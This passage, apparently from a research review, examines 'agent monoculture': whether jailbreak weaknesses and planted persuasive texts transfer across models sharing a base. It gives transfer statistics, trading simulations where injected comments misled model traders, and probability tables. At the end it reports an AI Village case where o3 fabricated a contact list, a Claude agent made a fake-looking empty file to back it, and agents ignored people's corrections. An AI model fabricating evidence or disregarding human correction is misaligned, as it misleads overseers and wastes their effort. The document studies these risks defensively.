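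Whether a prompt counts as generally strong depends on which models are compared. Jo and colleagues warn that, with a small set of models, an analyst can attribute all the agreement to difficult items and miss a weakness that the models share. All 150 models here have the same basic design and learned to refuse in the same way. A prompt that works on all of them might not work on models that another company trained differently.

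### Small models with the same safety training

None of the models had more than a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Smaller versions gave similar results. On one dataset, the gap between pairs sharing a run and pairs sharing only data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. Three sizes on one dataset aren't enough to tell what happens in a frontier model. Repeating the experiment at a larger scale would be expensive because it requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of high-end chip time.

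The safety training method was also the same throughout. When the team replaced the safety examples for the three base models from one dataset, the gap hardly changed (0.178 compared with 0.175). But both models in a pair still received the same training, whereas real developers adapt a shared base model in different ways, so 0.984 is probably close to the most that two of their models will have in common. Many agents run on the same finished model and differ only in their instructions. They may have even more in common, but the experiment didn't vary instructions.

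The classifier also made many mistakes, putting the average rate of non-refusal at 53% when an audit of its labels suggested about 28%. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the classifier's labels. The gap was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the classifier's, so classifier errors don't fully explain it. The success rates of the best prompts are less certain. If the classifier misread refusals of certain prompts in every model, those prompts would seem to work on all of them, and weaknesses would appear to carry over between models more than they do.

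Studies of larger models have found both limited and broad transfer of weaknesses. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report that weaknesses found in small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found some weaknesses that spanned many model families.

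### From a few base models to one message

The monoculture argument about agents has three premises:

1. Most agents run on a few base models.
2. Agents with the same base model share preferences.
3. One text can exploit a shared preference and so sway most of the agents that have it.

If all of these are true, one message could change the decisions of a large share of all agents at once.

There is good evidence that agents depend on a few model developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the main exceptions were Chinese products that ran on their developers' own models. Nine of the 30 let customers choose between model providers. These figures count products and model families, so they don't show how many working agents run on each base model.

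The evidence for shared preferences is weaker. Reward models inherit some values from their base models, but the clearest differences were in how they ranked single words. The 150 models add indirect support because they show that a pretraining run can leave very specific traces that survive identical safety training.

Financial simulations show that one text can mislead a whole population of models. In the main experiments of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), copies of one model traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped twice, and the model traders received a signal of that value. When they also read a mixture of ordinary market comments, every order they placed moved the price toward the true value, and the price tracked that value better as the share of model traders rose.

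The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The damage grew with the share of model traders, the opposite of what had happened with ordinary comments.

This is strong evidence that one text can sway many agents, but weak evidence that a shared base model is the reason. The comments told the traders outright to use a lower estimate, and all three models were misled, even though they came from two companies. Each simulated market also contained only one model, so we can't tell whether a market with a mix of models would have resisted better.

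### One text and a hundred agents

A simple calculation shows the benefits and limits of mixing base models. Suppose a text has a 0.1 probability of swaying any given lineage, and that it sways either every agent in a lineage or none. One population has 100 agents of a single lineage. Another has four lineages of 25 agents each, and the text's effect on each lineage is independent of its effect on the others.

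| Agents swayed | One lineage | Four independent lineages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 65.61% |
| 25 | – | 29.16% |
| 50 | – | 4.86% |
| 75 | – | 0.36% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.01% |

The expected number of agents swayed is 10 in both populations. With one lineage, all 100 agents are swayed with probability 0.1. With four lineages of 25 agents each, all 100 are swayed only if the text works on every lineage, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. But the probability that the text works on at least one lineage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.34.

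Mixing lineages therefore makes total failure much rarer and partial failure more common. Whether this helps depends on how the harm grows with the number of agents swayed. If each swayed agent makes one bad purchase, the expected loss stays the same. If the agents decide by majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 10% to 0.37%. If they all hold the same secret, the chance that at least one leaks it rises from 10% to 34%.

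Real agents of one lineage also won't all react identically. Suppose a text that works on a lineage sways each of its agents with probability 0.9. It will then sway about 90 agents out of 100, but the chance that it sways all 100 is less than one in 30,000. The chance that it sways at least 80 is a more useful measure. That chance is still about 10% with one lineage and 0.01% with four, because three lineages contain only 75 agents, so the text must work on all four.

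### When different lineages fall for the same text

This result depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which is almost certainly wrong, because some texts will persuade every model by what they say. To allow for this, we can suppose that a few texts sway all four lineages and the rest affect each lineage independently, while keeping the overall probability for any one lineage at 0.1. The table shows the results for different correlations between lineages.

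| Population | Correlation between lineages | All 100 agents swayed | At least 25 swayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four lineages | 0 | 0.01% | 34% |
| Four lineages | 0.4 | 4.3% | 25% |
| Four lineages | 0.8 | 8.2% | 15% |
| One lineage | – | 10% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.4, about 4.3% of texts sway every lineage, and the rest have a 6% chance of swaying each one. A total failure is then more than 400 times as likely as under independence. If texts differ gradually in persuasiveness (following a beta distribution) instead of dividing into two groups, the same correlation gives a 2% chance of total failure, which is still far higher than under independence.

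Correlations of this size are realistic for mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that forecasting errors correlated at 0.679 between agents on the same model and at 0.396 between agents on different models. By the formula for effective votes, ten agents count as 1.4 independent forecasters in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Ross and colleagues also compared how seven models traded in 64 scenarios, after removing each model's ordinary response to the gap between price and value. The remaining variation suggests that no mixture of these models, however large, could cut the variance of their average behavior by much more than half.

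In the trading comparison, more capable models behaved more alike, while whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs all came from seven models, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results. But the pattern matches what Goel and colleagues found for mistakes on exam questions.

The correlation may be even higher for weak refusals. Among Chang and colleagues' models, pairs that shared neither a run nor data had profiles that correlated at 0.779, close to the 0.8 in the table. The two quantities differ slightly, because a profile records how often each prompt works rather than whether one text sways a lineage. The models' shared safety training may also have raised the 0.779.

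A sender who can try several texts weakens the protection further. Suppose there are 20 texts, each with an independent 10% chance of working on any given lineage. The chance that at least one works on a particular lineage is 88%. Even if the four lineages are fully independent, the chance that every lineage is swayed by at least one of the 20 texts is about 60%, compared with 0.01% for a single text.

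### Weak refusals and exploitable preferences

An exploitable preference differs from a weak refusal, which is a failure of safety training, because it affects choices in which there is nothing to refuse. For example, a harmless change of wording might make a purchasing agent choose the more expensive of two honest offers. Its safety training would not have failed, and a test of how it handles harmful requests would not detect the problem.

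Preferences may also spread through a population of models differently from weak refusals. Developers teach refusals late in training, look for gaps and repair them. A preference might come from pretraining text that nearly every developer uses, in which case models from separate runs could share it more widely than they share weak refusals. Preferences could just as well be more specific to one run. Chang and colleagues measured only refusals in the 150 models, so their results don't show which is the case.

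*Model Hypnosis* (2026) comes closest to testing exploitable preferences directly. It tested whether small cues in a text, chosen to push one model's answers in a particular direction, would push other models' answers the same way. They did for most pairs of the 16 models tested, especially pairs from the same family, though only some types of cue carried over.

This result supports the idea that one text can influence many models, and that related models are somewhat more likely to respond alike. But models that shift in the same direction may shift by very different amounts. A cue could raise the chance of a choice from 50% to 90% in one model and from 50% to 51% in another. The comparison is also between families, so it can't show whether related models respond alike because of a shared base model, similar training data or similar post-training.

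A text can influence a model through its meaning or through a quirk of that model. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) uses this difference to test whether models are related. A plain request for the letter "c" will work on almost any model, so the method searches for text that makes one family favor an arbitrary choice while affecting an unrelated model as little as possible. Sharing a base model should matter most for influence through quirks, while a message that persuades by its meaning could work on every family.

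As far as we know, nobody has directly tested whether a text that exploits one model's preference works better on models with the same base than on equally capable models with different bases. The 150 models would be a good place to start, since Chang and colleagues have published the weights. A researcher could ask the models to choose between equally good options, find wording that shifts one model's choices, and compare how much it shifts the choices of models that share a training run with that model, only data, or neither.

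### Warnings about agents that share a model

Researchers and public bodies have warned about agent monoculture without waiting for such a test. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report supported by the Australian government, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the danger that one unusual or hostile input could cause every agent built on the same model to fail together. In its hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents adapted from one base model all miss the same new scheme, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate.

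*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a similar concern in software security, where one model writes a program, defends it and tests it. The model may tend to overlook the same flaws it tends to introduce, and fail to test for them. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one model provider could affect many agent products at once. They also see an advantage in concentration, since evaluators can focus on a handful of models.

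In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, state the warning mathematically. They assume that each agent has some losses of its own and some from a fault that affects every agent using the same AI model. As the number of agents grows, the separate losses average out, but the shared losses don't.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a shared fault causes every agent a loss of 100, and there are no other losses. The expected loss per agent is 2, but the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases is 100 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 40, whether there are a hundred agents or a million. If each agent instead had its own independent 2% chance of the same loss, the average in a very large population would stay close to 2 even in the worst 5% of cases. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring after the fact can't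 remove this risk and recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Their numbers are illustrative, so the proof shows that a common fault sets a lower limit on risk, but not how high that limit is for real agents.

They also prove that even if every agent runs on a different model and has independent faults, a shared risk remains if the agents copy one another more under stress. The proof doesn't establish how often agents behave this way, but in at least one case a false belief spread through a mixed group.

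*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organize an event. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a name that made it look real, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The report recommends using a variety of models but concludes from this case that variety can slow the spread of an error without stopping it.
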